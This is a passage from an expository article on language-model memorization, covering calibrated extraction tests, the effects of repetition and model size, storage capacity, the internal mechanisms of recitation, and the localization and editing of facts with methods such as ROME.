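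Larger models quote more loosely in some tests and more exactly in others. For *Gatsby*, the exact suffix's share of the near-verbatim probability fell as the Llama 2 models grew. For a collection of company emails, that share rose steeply with size in the Pythia models. The researchers leave the cause of the difference open.

### Ruling out a good guess

All three measures can count a predictable passage as memorized. A Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a sequence from a list of medical abbreviations. Pythia 6.9B continued it word for word, although the sequence occurred only once in its training data. A copy of the model saved before training reached that sequence produced the same continuation, so the match is not evidence that the model memorized the sequence from that one occurrence.

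*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a larger test, which removed from the training data every verbatim copy of 1,000 sequences that a small OLMo 2 model could complete exactly. A model trained on the reduced data could still complete a substantial fraction of them. It may have predicted some of these without having stored them, but removing exact copies leaves near-copies in place, and many of the sequences that the original model could complete were software licences, which exist in many slightly different versions.

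Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing training passages with similar passages that the model can't have seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data, dated January 2021 to December 2023, and 5,000 controls from 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model a 50-token prefix from each passage and scored both groups' suffixes in the same way.

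The controls then set the threshold. Suppose the researcher will accept a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that one unseen passage in a thousand may wrongly count as memorized. With $N$ controls and a rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $K$th-highest control score, where

$$K = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor = \lfloor 0.001 \times 5001 \rfloor = 5 .$$

A passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the fifth-best control. An unseen passage would be equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001 scores, so its chance of being in the top five would be 5 in 5,001, or almost exactly 0.1%. This works for any scoring method, but only if the controls differ from the training passages solely in being absent from the training data.

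The comparison shows that a short match is weak evidence that a passage is stored word for word. With greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate from the controls was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be due to predictability, though the result doesn't identify which passages. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and the false-positive rate was 0.04%, which came from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

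The threshold also depends strongly on suffix length. To hold false positives at 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 0.95, while a 50-token suffix needs only about 0.000009. The fixed threshold of 0.001 is therefore cautious for 50 tokens but would be far too low for 10. The 50-token suffix gives better evidence even though its raw rate is lower. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues count 2.64% of the training passages as memorized with 50-token suffixes and 1.06% with 10-token ones.

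Controls are hard to keep clean, and a few contaminated ones can change the estimate a lot. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, and removing them raised the estimate at the strictest possible setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. Such contamination makes the test too cautious, so it doesn't cast doubt on the passages the test counts as memorized.

### Stored but almost never recited

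The same comparison can detect memorization of passages that a model would almost never produce. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired books from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. They scored every overlapping 50-token suffix and removed passages that quoted older sources. They then set each threshold just above the highest remaining score in the later book. For the 70B model, the thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$.

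At the highest of these thresholds, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorized. But a suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book could be reproduced within 100,000 tries. Another novel from the training data, *Killer Instinct*, showed almost no sign of memorization.

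The 68.5% figure is less reliable than the Wikipedia results. Each threshold is set by the single best passage in one other book, which may not be equally predictable, and the method gives no false-positive rate. Still, information about wording can clearly raise a passage's probability by many orders of magnitude without enabling the model to quote it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it beats its controls and the model produces it within a realistic number of tries.

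A passage that fails an extraction test may still be stored. The calibration limits how often the test counts an unseen passage as memorized, but not how many memorized passages it misses. A different prefix might work better, as it did for the Shakespeare sonnet that a model could continue only from further into the poem, and so might a more sensitive score. For *Hubble*, a set of models built to study memorization, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted Wikipedia passages in the training data of an 8B model. The model predicted the planted passages measurably better than unseen ones after four copies, but an exact-match test found a difference only after 16.

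### Repetition and model size

Repeating a text in the training data makes a model more likely to memorize it word for word. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe this as the most widely confirmed finding in the field. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which extraction rose more than proportionally with the number of copies. In ordinary training data, though, the most repeated texts also tend to be formulaic, so the effect of repetition is hard to separate from that of predictability.

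Wei and colleagues avoided this by choosing at random which passages to insert into the training text and whether to insert them 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. More copies led to stronger memorization, and the larger model memorized passages from fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token training set, so memorization depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the rest of the training text.

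Memorization also depended on when the passages appeared in training. When the researchers inserted them only during the first quarter, the model did not remember them. Passages inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread over the whole of training. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found a hint of the opposite, with earlier passages remembered somewhat better. But those models were trained with a method that skips some tokens in each passage to discourage verbatim memory, and they showed no verbatim memorization even of passages repeated 128 times. The effect of repetition therefore depends on how a model is trained.

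Even many repetitions don't guarantee a perfect quotation. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a book passage that occurred 128 times in training. An ordinarily trained model assigned its exact 32-token continuation a probability of 0.71, so about three in ten attempts would contain an error. The study also found less verbatim memorization in a Llama model with 1 billion weights than in one with 3 billion.

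A larger model is also better at guessing text it hasn't memorized, which could make it appear to have memorized more. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues checked for this by calibrating each size of OLMo 2 against its own scores on the controls. With the false positive rate held just below 0.1%, 2.74% of Wikipedia passages counted as memorized for the 7B model, 3.68% for the 13B and 3.70% for the 32B. At a looser 1%, the shares were 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38%. Memorization of exact wording therefore increases with model size, though the 13B and 32B models were about equal at the stricter setting.

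### How many bits a weight can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the total storage of small models by training them on random tokens, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits to record, so a sequence takes 704. The model's predictions make it possible to record a sequence more briefly, and the saving is the amount that the model has memorized. For $N$ sequences $s_1,\dots,s_N$,

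$$\text{bits memorized} \;=\; 704\,N \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(-\log_2 P(s_i)\bigr).$$

As the researchers added sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at a maximum that grew in proportion to the size of the model. A model with 6.86 million weights reached about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 sequences. The models stored an average of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

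Other set-ups give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model, and measured 2.00 bits per weight on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which may be less than the true capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure of 3.6 with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for invented facts. Longer training might raise some of these numbers, so they are best read as lower bounds for particular conditions.

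Llama 3.1 405B is about 20,000 times larger than the largest model in that capacity experiment. If 3.6 bits per weight still held at that size, the model could store about a tenth of a bit for each token of its training text. A single passage, though, would use very little of the total capacity. Suppose a model that had never seen the Ostrey sentence gave its tokens an average probability of one in eight. Each token would then take three bits to record, and the whole sentence would take about 90, or the capacity of 25 weights. A more predictable sentence would take fewer bits, which fits the Stanford post's finding that well-trained models had more trouble memorizing passages after the researchers shuffled the tokens.

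Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With enough text, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so prediction could account for all the successful extractions. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that extraction can still be reliable evidence of memorization, because some of the supposedly unseen text may have near-copies in the training data and a calibrated test can still separate memorization from prediction. The two results are compatible if models store repeated passages strongly enough to quote them, but not most passages that occur only once.

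### A changed comma and a changed year

Near-verbatim measures are the most relevant of these tests to near-quotes, but edit distance counts a changed comma and a changed year the same. Two of the Wikipedia passages that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues examined show this. In a passage about Batman, OLMo 2 32B moved a full stop inside a closing quotation mark. In a passage about the Academy Awards, OLMo 2 13B changed the "International Feature Film Executive Committee" to the "International Feature Film Award Committee". Both outputs have an edit distance of 1, but only the second misnames the body that oversees the award.

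A limit of five edits allows much worse errors. "The Ostrey Bridge opened to carts on 12 June 1851" changes the day, month and year, probably by editing three or four tokens, and would still count as a near-verbatim match if the rest of the sentence were intact. A paraphrase with the correct date would not count. The 2.57% for OLMo 2 and the 0.716 for *Gatsby* therefore measure how often a model comes close to the wording of a source, not how often the result is accurate. To measure accuracy, a researcher would have to sort the edits by whether they change a name, a date, a number or the sense of the sentence, and add up the probability of each kind separately.

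## How a model reproduces a memorized passage

Extraction tests can show that a model reproduces a passage, but not how it produces the right continuation from the prefix. Some researchers have traced recitation to small parts of a model, in one case a single attention head. Others have found that a model produces much of a recited passage the same way it predicts any other text.

The first Harry Potter book opens with a sentence in which the Dursleys "were proud to say that they were perfectly normal". Suppose the prefix stops after "they were". For each prefix token, the model holds a set of numbers, its internal state at that position, which every layer updates. In each layer, attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms the state at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the state at the final position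 to score every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has memorized the sentence, "perfectly" gets the highest score, and "normal" does at the next step.

### What the prefix has to contain

The prefix doesn't have to be exact. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts prompted Pythia 6.9B with altered versions of the Dursley sentence. The model still gave the original ending when the address was changed to number ten or to Oak Street, and even when the family was called Slytherin and lived at number twenty-one. When the family was called Kingsley and the address was left unchanged, the model instead wrote that they were proud parents of a baby boy.

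Two prompts about a Weasley family show how hard it is to predict which changes to a prompt will alter the model's ending. When the prompt described the Weasleys as "residing at four Privet Drive", the model gave the memorized ending. When it described them as "of number four, Privet Drive", which is closer to the original, the model wrote that they were expecting their first child. In general, replacing a word with a related one was more likely to preserve the memorized ending than replacing it with a random one, but there were exceptions in both cases.

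Changing a single token in the prompt can also disrupt recall of a memorized passage. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model that recited 442 of the 13,450 paragraphs they tested. In each 50-token prefix, they replaced one token at a time with a random one. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, cut the exact match by 45 tokens out of 50. The altered continuations were mostly still grammatical and sensible, so a reader who didn't know the original would have little reason to suspect them.

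Text after a gap helps a model recall a memorized passage much less than the text before it, called the prefix. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* tested models that had learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides. The text after the gap wasn't enough to recover a memorized passage, and recall still depended strongly on the prefix. The position of the prefix can matter too. *Apertus* cites earlier work in which recall was strongest when the prefix was at the start of the model's input and weakened as the prefix moved further from the start.

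### From a possible word to a confident choice

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, examined how a memorized word emerges inside a model. They converted the state at every layer, not just the last, into probabilities for the next token. This roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

The study used idioms because many of them can be completed only from memory. After "crying over spilt", general knowledge of English would allow "wine", "water" or "juice", so a model that predicts "milk" has very likely memorized the phrase. The study excluded idioms whose last word is easy to guess, such as "boys will be boys", which left 814. GPT-2 large completed 392 of them.

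For these 392 idioms, the right word emerged in two steps. It rose from around 3,000th place in the model's ranking to near the top by layer 20 of 36, but its probability was still below 0.1. In the remaining layers, its probability rose steeply, to more than 0.6 on average. In ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, the two steps were less distinct and the final probability was only about 0.2. Switching off feed-forward neurons in early layers impaired recall of the idioms, but switching them off in upper layers did not. Haviv and colleagues concluded that models store and retrieve memorized phrases in the early layers.

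Idioms are short and common, and the test covers only their last word, so the result may not apply to whole paragraphs. The second step also occurs with passages the model has not memorized. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, took the same kind of reading from memorized and unmemorized passages in six families of models. The probability of the next token rose sharply in the later layers for both, but it reached a much higher level for memorized tokens, often by more than 0.5.

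Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured this confidence as the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, the average gap was 8.79 for memorized text and 2.01 for other text. A gap of $g$ makes the first token $e^g$ times as probable as the second, so these averages correspond to ratios of about 6,600 to 1 and 7 to 1. In memorized text, attention heads also more often put almost all their weight on a single earlier token, and different heads more often put it on the same one. However, memorized text tends to be predictable, and the comparison didn't match the two groups for predictability, so some of the difference may be due to predictability rather than memory.

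### The case for a particular location

Stoehr and colleagues calculated gradients to look for the weights involved. A weight's gradient measures how much the model's error on a passage would change if the weight changed slightly. For memorized paragraphs, the gradients were concentrated in the lower layers, and attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. This head attended mainly to rare tokens such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", which were often the tokens that disrupted a recitation when replaced.

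This suggests that the head may use rare words to identify the passage. "Dursley" narrows the choice to very few of the thousands of texts that could follow a prefix made only of common words. But the gradients also pointed to many other parts of the model, and Stoehr and colleagues describe memorization as spread across several layers and components.

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched the same small model for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that account for most of a behaviour on their own, here at least 85% of it. They shortened the prefixes of memorized Wikipedia passages until the model was one token away from leaving the original. In one case, the memorized text ended a sentence after "is a Polish weightlifter", but the model gave a higher probability to continuing with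 "who".

The researchers then looked for two circuits, one that makes the model start on the memorized path and one that keeps it there. The first had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and the second had 14. When they disrupted the 141 connections in text already on the memorized path, the model chose the memorized token in about 13% of cases, down from 97%. The larger circuit could therefore both start a recitation and keep it going. The smaller circuit did poorly at starting one.

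The researchers found the circuits using Wikipedia, but could also use them to stop the model from reciting computer code, emails and web pages. Making the model recite these other kinds of text was much harder. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger starts recitation, while the information about the passages is spread more widely through the model. This would also explain why they could easily disrupt recitation even though Stoehr and colleagues had found memorized passages harder to corrupt than other text.

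The evidence for such a trigger is still thin. The disruption worked by inserting internal values from carefully matched texts. With the values set to zero or to an average instead, the circuits no longer behaved as expected. In addition, many of the example passages were stock biographies of athletes, so the 141 connections may partly determine which of two common ways the model continues a biography.

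### Planting passages in a model's training

To separate memory from ordinary prediction, a researcher needs to know what the model would have written if it had never seen the passage. Huang and colleagues therefore continued training two copies of a partly trained version of Pythia on the same data, except that the treatment copy also saw planted passages and the control copy did not. The planted passages came from a collection of 100 published after Pythia's training data ended, including news reports, scientific papers and code in new programming languages.

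The models reproduced very little of a passage after a single exposure. The researchers showed single passages to the 2.8B and 6.9B models once and tested them repeatedly over the next 200 training steps. At its best, the 6.9B model reproduced an average of 12 tokens in a row, with a standard deviation of 3.7. For passages with shuffled tokens, it reproduced about five. These conditions probably favoured memorization, because each training step contained 128 passages, compared with 1,024 in Pythia's original training. Even so, 12 tokens is less than half of the Ostrey sentence. A single exposure might still have raised the probability of later tokens, which this test would not detect.

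Some passages do seem to contradict this result, because a model can recite them although they appear only once or twice in its training data. Huang and colleagues examined such cases by hand and found four explanations:

| Kind of passage | Share | Why the model can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The prefix supplies the parts that vary |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies differ only in spacing, punctuation or a few words |
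| Induction | 17% | The text repeats itself or counts upwards |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common phrases in a way the prefix makes clear |

For example, a verse from the Psalms can look rare if a search for exact copies misses other editions of the Bible. The model has memorized the verse, but from many exposures.

Models that were better at predicting language also memorized more. With the same number of exposures, later Pythia checkpoints reproduced longer stretches than earlier ones. The 2.8B model memorized longer stretches than the 160M model after half as many exposures. This would make sense if a model only has to store what it can't predict, because a better model would then have less to store. If recitation relied on a separate store, it's not obvious why a better grasp of English would help.

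### Swapping internal states

Huang and colleagues then measured how much of a recited passage a model could predict without having memorized it. They examined 2,000 tokens that the 160M treatment model had produced while reciting 120 planted passages. The control model, which had never seen these passages, predicted about 25% of the tokens correctly. A larger model would probably predict more than a quarter of an ordinary passage, because the 160M model is very small and some of the planted passages were shuffled and almost impossible to predict.

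For the other tokens, the researchers copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model while both read the same prefix. Copying the last layer's states made the control model produce the next memorized token 85% of the time, so the two models' states were largely interchangeable. Copying a single component's states could make it produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row.

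They also tested whether a component had learned anything special for the planted passages. In one version of the swap, the control model received the component's output from the treatment model. In another it received only the input, and had to compute the output with its own weights. If $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are the success rates of these two swaps, and $p_{\text{none}}$ is the rate when the component receives neither, then

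$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

is the share of the component's effect that the control model's own weights can reproduce. With invented rates of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, $R$ would be 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. The control model had never learned the passage, so that 60% would come from abilities it had gained from other text.

$R$ was above 0.5 for most components but fell to about 0.3 in a few low layers, where the two models differed more. Huang and colleagues think some of the memorized information is stored in those layers, which fits the gradients that Stoehr and colleagues found in lower layers. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone could remove the stored information cleanly. In another experiment, the 160M model could still memorize frequently repeated passages when the researchers froze its attention heads. Attention learned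 from other text was enough to carry the information, so the model must have stored the new passages outside the attention heads in that experiment.

They conclude that a model stores information about some tokens of a passage and fills in the others by ordinary prediction. Stored and predicted tokens alternate within a sentence. A closing bracket depends on the opening one, and the object of a verb depends on the verb, whether or not the model has seen the passage. In text with no clear structure, more tokens depended on rare words in the prefix. In the Ostrey sentence, a model would need little stored information to write "to" after "opened", but it could not predict "1847" from knowledge of English alone.

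Because the information is spread over many tokens, a model that no longer recites a passage from one prompt can often still recite it from another. Huang and colleagues took passages that GPT-Neo 125M had supposedly unlearned and tried about 1,000 altered prompts on each. After two of the three removal methods, the model could still recite 22% of the passages in full with the original prompt and 56% with the altered ones. The altered prompts gave the model many more chances, and some included up to 20 further tokens of the passage, but the result still shows that the wording had survived in many cases where the standard test no longer detected it.

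### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

If a passage can be part memory and part prediction, some passages should depend on memory much more than others. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) divided the passages that Pythia models reproduce into three kinds. Every passage passed the exact-match test with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix.

| Kind | Rule | Typical text |
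|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | Software licences, website code, scripture |
| Reconstruction | Repeats a short sequence or counts upwards | Chapter indexes, numbered lists |
| Recollection | Neither of these | Legal or religious text, often close to a common version |

Recitation accounted for most of the reproduced text in models of every size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of the total in the 70M model to 11.3% in the 12B model. Reconstruction barely increased, probably because even a tiny model can continue a numbered list. Treating the three kinds separately also made it easier to predict which passages a model would memorize. Rare tokens, for instance, made recollection less likely.

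Recollection is the doubtful category because it suggests that models can learn a passage from a handful of exposures, which the results from the planted passages make hard to believe. Prashanth and colleagues themselves note that many examples are legal or religious texts with small differences in translation or numbering. Such passages may have dozens of near-copies that the count of exact copies leaves out.

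Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the three kinds differ inside the model. They made images of how Pythia's attention heads linked the tokens of each passage, then trained small image classifiers to sort them. If two kinds of memorization use attention differently, a classifier should be able to tell them apart. The researchers compared 54 ways of dividing the passages by the classifier's score on whichever category it recognized worst. The original division, with unmemorized text as a fourth category, scored 64.7%. The best division scored 89.0%, and had only three categories:

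- Guess: the prefix largely determines the continuation.
- Recall: the model reproduces the passage, but the prefix doesn't largely determine it.
- Non-memorized: the model doesn't reproduce the passage.

Sorting into three categories is easier than sorting into four, but the gap remained large after the researchers adjusted for this. The exact definition of "guess" mattered little. A version that kept the old definition of reconstruction and merged recitation with recollection scored 87.7%, so most of the improvement came from dropping the distinction between passages with many copies and passages with few.

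The two kinds of memorized text also depended on different layers. Guessed passages relied on attention in the lower layers, where heads linked the continuation to similar words in the prefix. Recalled passages relied on the top layers, where each token drew on the few tokens just before it. Dentan and colleagues interpret this short-range attention as filling the gaps between stored tokens during recitation. They also found that 54% of the samples in the study by Stoehr and colleagues were computer code, and therefore suggest that the rare-token head mainly helps with guessing.

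That explanation probably isn't complete, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive text from their samples and still found lower layers the most involved in memorization. But they measured which weights change as a model learns a passage, while Dentan and colleagues measured which attention links distinguish passages as the model reproduces them. A model could store information in its lower layers and use its upper layers to turn that information into words. The classifiers also didn't use the feed-forward parts, and nobody disrupted the attention links they picked out, so the evidence for a division between regions is only correlational.

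### When in training memorization happens

Eichin and colleagues followed memorized passages through the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. By step 256 of about 143,000, the 1B model's average error on memorized passages with more than five copies had diverged from its error on comparable unmemorized passages. Passages with five copies or fewer diverged by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, nearly twice the share in unmemorized ones. Its score on a basic grammar test levelled off at about the same time, so memorization developed alongside general language ability.

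Why do some passages need so much repetition? Eichin and colleagues answered this by calculating how a single training update affects the error on a passage $x$:

$$\text{change in error on } x \;=\; -\,\lVert \Phi(x)\rVert\;\lVert u\rVert\;\cos\bigl(\Phi(x),u\bigr).$$

Here $u$ is the amount the update subtracts from each weight, and $\Phi(x)$ points in the direction in which the error on $x$ rises fastest. The length of $u$ is the size of the update, and the length of $\Phi(x)$ measures how sensitive the passage is to it. The update lowers the error if the cosine is positive, raises it if the cosine is negative, and has no effect on the passage if the cosine is zero.

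The cosine for updates from the passage itself averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with many copies, about 0.25 for memorized passages with few copies, and about 0.18 for unmemorized passages. The cosine for updates from other training text was negative for the passages with many copies and close to zero for the rest. Other text was therefore constantly overwriting the frequently repeated passages, mainly in the lower layers, and each new copy partly restored them. This may explain why the Hubble models did not remember passages that they saw only in the first quarter of training. The overwriting was weaker in larger models, which could be one reason they memorize more.

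These results support the distinction that Dentan and colleagues dropped, because rare and frequent passages behaved differently during training even if the model later reproduces them the same way. But Eichin and colleagues counted only exact copies. Near-copies elsewhere in the training data could have reinforced the "rare" passages and made the other updates look harmless. The analysis also used only 32 passages in each of four groups, and it simulated updates at saved points in training because the full record wasn't available.

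When Eichin and colleagues repeated the exact-match test on passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, between 10 and 20% failed. They suspect that tiny numerical differences between computers caused the failures, since only a small fraction of the tokens had changed. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, such a difference can turn an exact quote into a near-quote.

Passages can also differ widely in how fast a model learns them during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), some of the sequences that models memorized were already almost perfectly predictable before fine-tuning. Others became much more predictable after a single training step, and for a smaller number, predictability rose slowly. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during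 training, notes that very basic gaps remain in what is known about how memorization develops.

### Whether the findings hold in larger models

Much of the detailed evidence comes from very small models. The rare-token head and the two circuits were found in GPT-Neo 125M, and the experiments that swapped internal states used a 160M model. Huang and colleagues checked one part of their account in Pythia 6.9B, where many memorized tokens again didn't depend on the prefix. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that removing different sets of heads could suppress recitation in models of up to 6.9 billion weights, which is evidence against a single location for recitation at that size.

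Chen and colleagues ran the broadest check, covering 20 models. Most model families ranged from 1 to 32 billion weights, and Pythia included smaller models. They disabled attention heads one at a time and recorded which 20% mattered most for reciting each passage. In OLMo 2 32B, two passages of the same type, such as two pieces of code, shared 91% of these heads on average. Different types of text shared only 21%, compared with 11% expected by chance. About 1.4% of the heads in OLMo 3 32B mattered for every type of text, but none did in Pythia 12B.

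The important layers also differed between model families but were similar within each family, whatever the model's size. A head or layer found in Pythia may therefore have no counterpart in a model trained on other data. The kind of text also matters. In Pythia 12B, 74% of the memorized sequences were code or other strictly formatted text, and fewer than 9% were ordinary prose. Larger models in most families memorized a greater share of prose, the kind of text people usually ask a model to quote.

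## How a model stores a fact apart from any one wording

A model can recite a passage just by continuing it from its opening, but to answer a question such as "When could carts first cross the Ostrey Bridge?", it has to retrieve the same information from different words. Researchers usually study this with facts written as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Here the subject is "the Ostrey Bridge", the relation is "opened to carts in" and the object is "1847". The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object.

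### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed facts through two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple", they describe three steps:

1. Enrichment: at the last token of "Beats Music", the early feed-forward layers add information about the company to the model's internal state. The model hasn't processed "is owned by" at this position, so it adds many attributes at once.
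2. Passing on the relation: attention brings information from "is owned by" to the last position in the prompt.
3. Extraction: in higher layers, attention heads at the last position read the enriched state of the subject and pick out the attribute that fits the relation.

One experiment blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before the subject's attributes do.

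To see what enrichment adds, they converted the state at the subject's last token into its most likely words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. Because the measure only counts related words, it shows that the model has assembled material about the subject but not that the material is accurate.

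Extraction was less uniform. For 68% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top word. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads were selecting it and not just copying the most prominent word. In about a third of these extractions, a head's weights linked the subject's name to the answer, which suggests that attention heads store some facts too.

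In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) give a different account of the last step. In GPT-2 small, they found attention heads that carried the name "France" to the end of the prompt, where a later feed-forward layer turned it into "Paris". One of these heads could also produce some capitals by itself, so the two accounts overlap.

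### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Why would feed-forward layers hold facts? Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a layer works much like a lookup table with partial matches. It has two matrices of weights. Each row $k_i$ of one matrix is a key, and the matching row $v_i$ of the other is a value. For an internal state $x$, leaving out a constant term, the layer's output is

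$$\mathrm{FF}(x) \;=\; \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i ,$$

where $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. If a state matches three keys with strengths of 2, 0.5 and −1, the layer outputs $2v_1 + 0.5v_2$ and ignores the third value. In the simplest version of a stored fact, a key would match the state at the end of "the Ostrey Bridge" and its value would make "1847" more likely.

Real layers are messier, with some keys responding to wording and others to meaning. The researchers took 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the training passages that activated each key most strongly. Human annotators found a recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about meaning, such as television shows, even when the passages had few words in common.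 A key that detects a topic does not by itself store a fact about that topic.

A single key-value pair rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activated hundreds of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its values. Researchers still use the key-value interpretation. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these built-in memories with features that researchers extract using a separate tool, the sparse autoencoder.

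### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Before the blocking experiments, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had located facts by damaging a prompt and repairing it piece by piece. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The corrupted run adds random noise to the subject's tokens, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. The last run is corrupted as well, except that the researchers restore one internal state $h$ to its clean value. The effect of that state is the probability of the right answer that it brings back:

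$$\text{indirect effect of } h \;=\; P_{\text{corrupted, } h \text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

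Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts in the feed-forward layers. They treated one of a layer's matrices, $W$, as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. (Here a key is the whole pattern of activity that a subject produces inside the layer, not a single row of weights.) To make the subject's key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$, they replaced $W$ with

$$\hat W \;=\; W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

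Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text and keeps the change small for other subjects' keys. This method is called rank-one model editing (ROME).

An edit to a fact should also work in other wordings, and it should leave similar subjects alone. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, each edit introduced a falsehood, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model preferred the new object or, for similar subjects, kept preferring the true one:

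| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning with a limit mostly taught the model a sentence rather than the fact it stated. After this edit about Curie, the model still described him as the discoverer of radium when the prompt was worded differently, whereas after the ROME edit it credited him with the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues report that editing late attention layers instead also left the model merely repeating the new statement. So a model can store the same information in a form tied to its wording or in a more general one, depending on which weights change and how.

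### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit doesn't confirm that the edited layer held the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, and many appeared to be stored outside the layers that editing methods usually change. They then edited each fact at several depths and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had located it.

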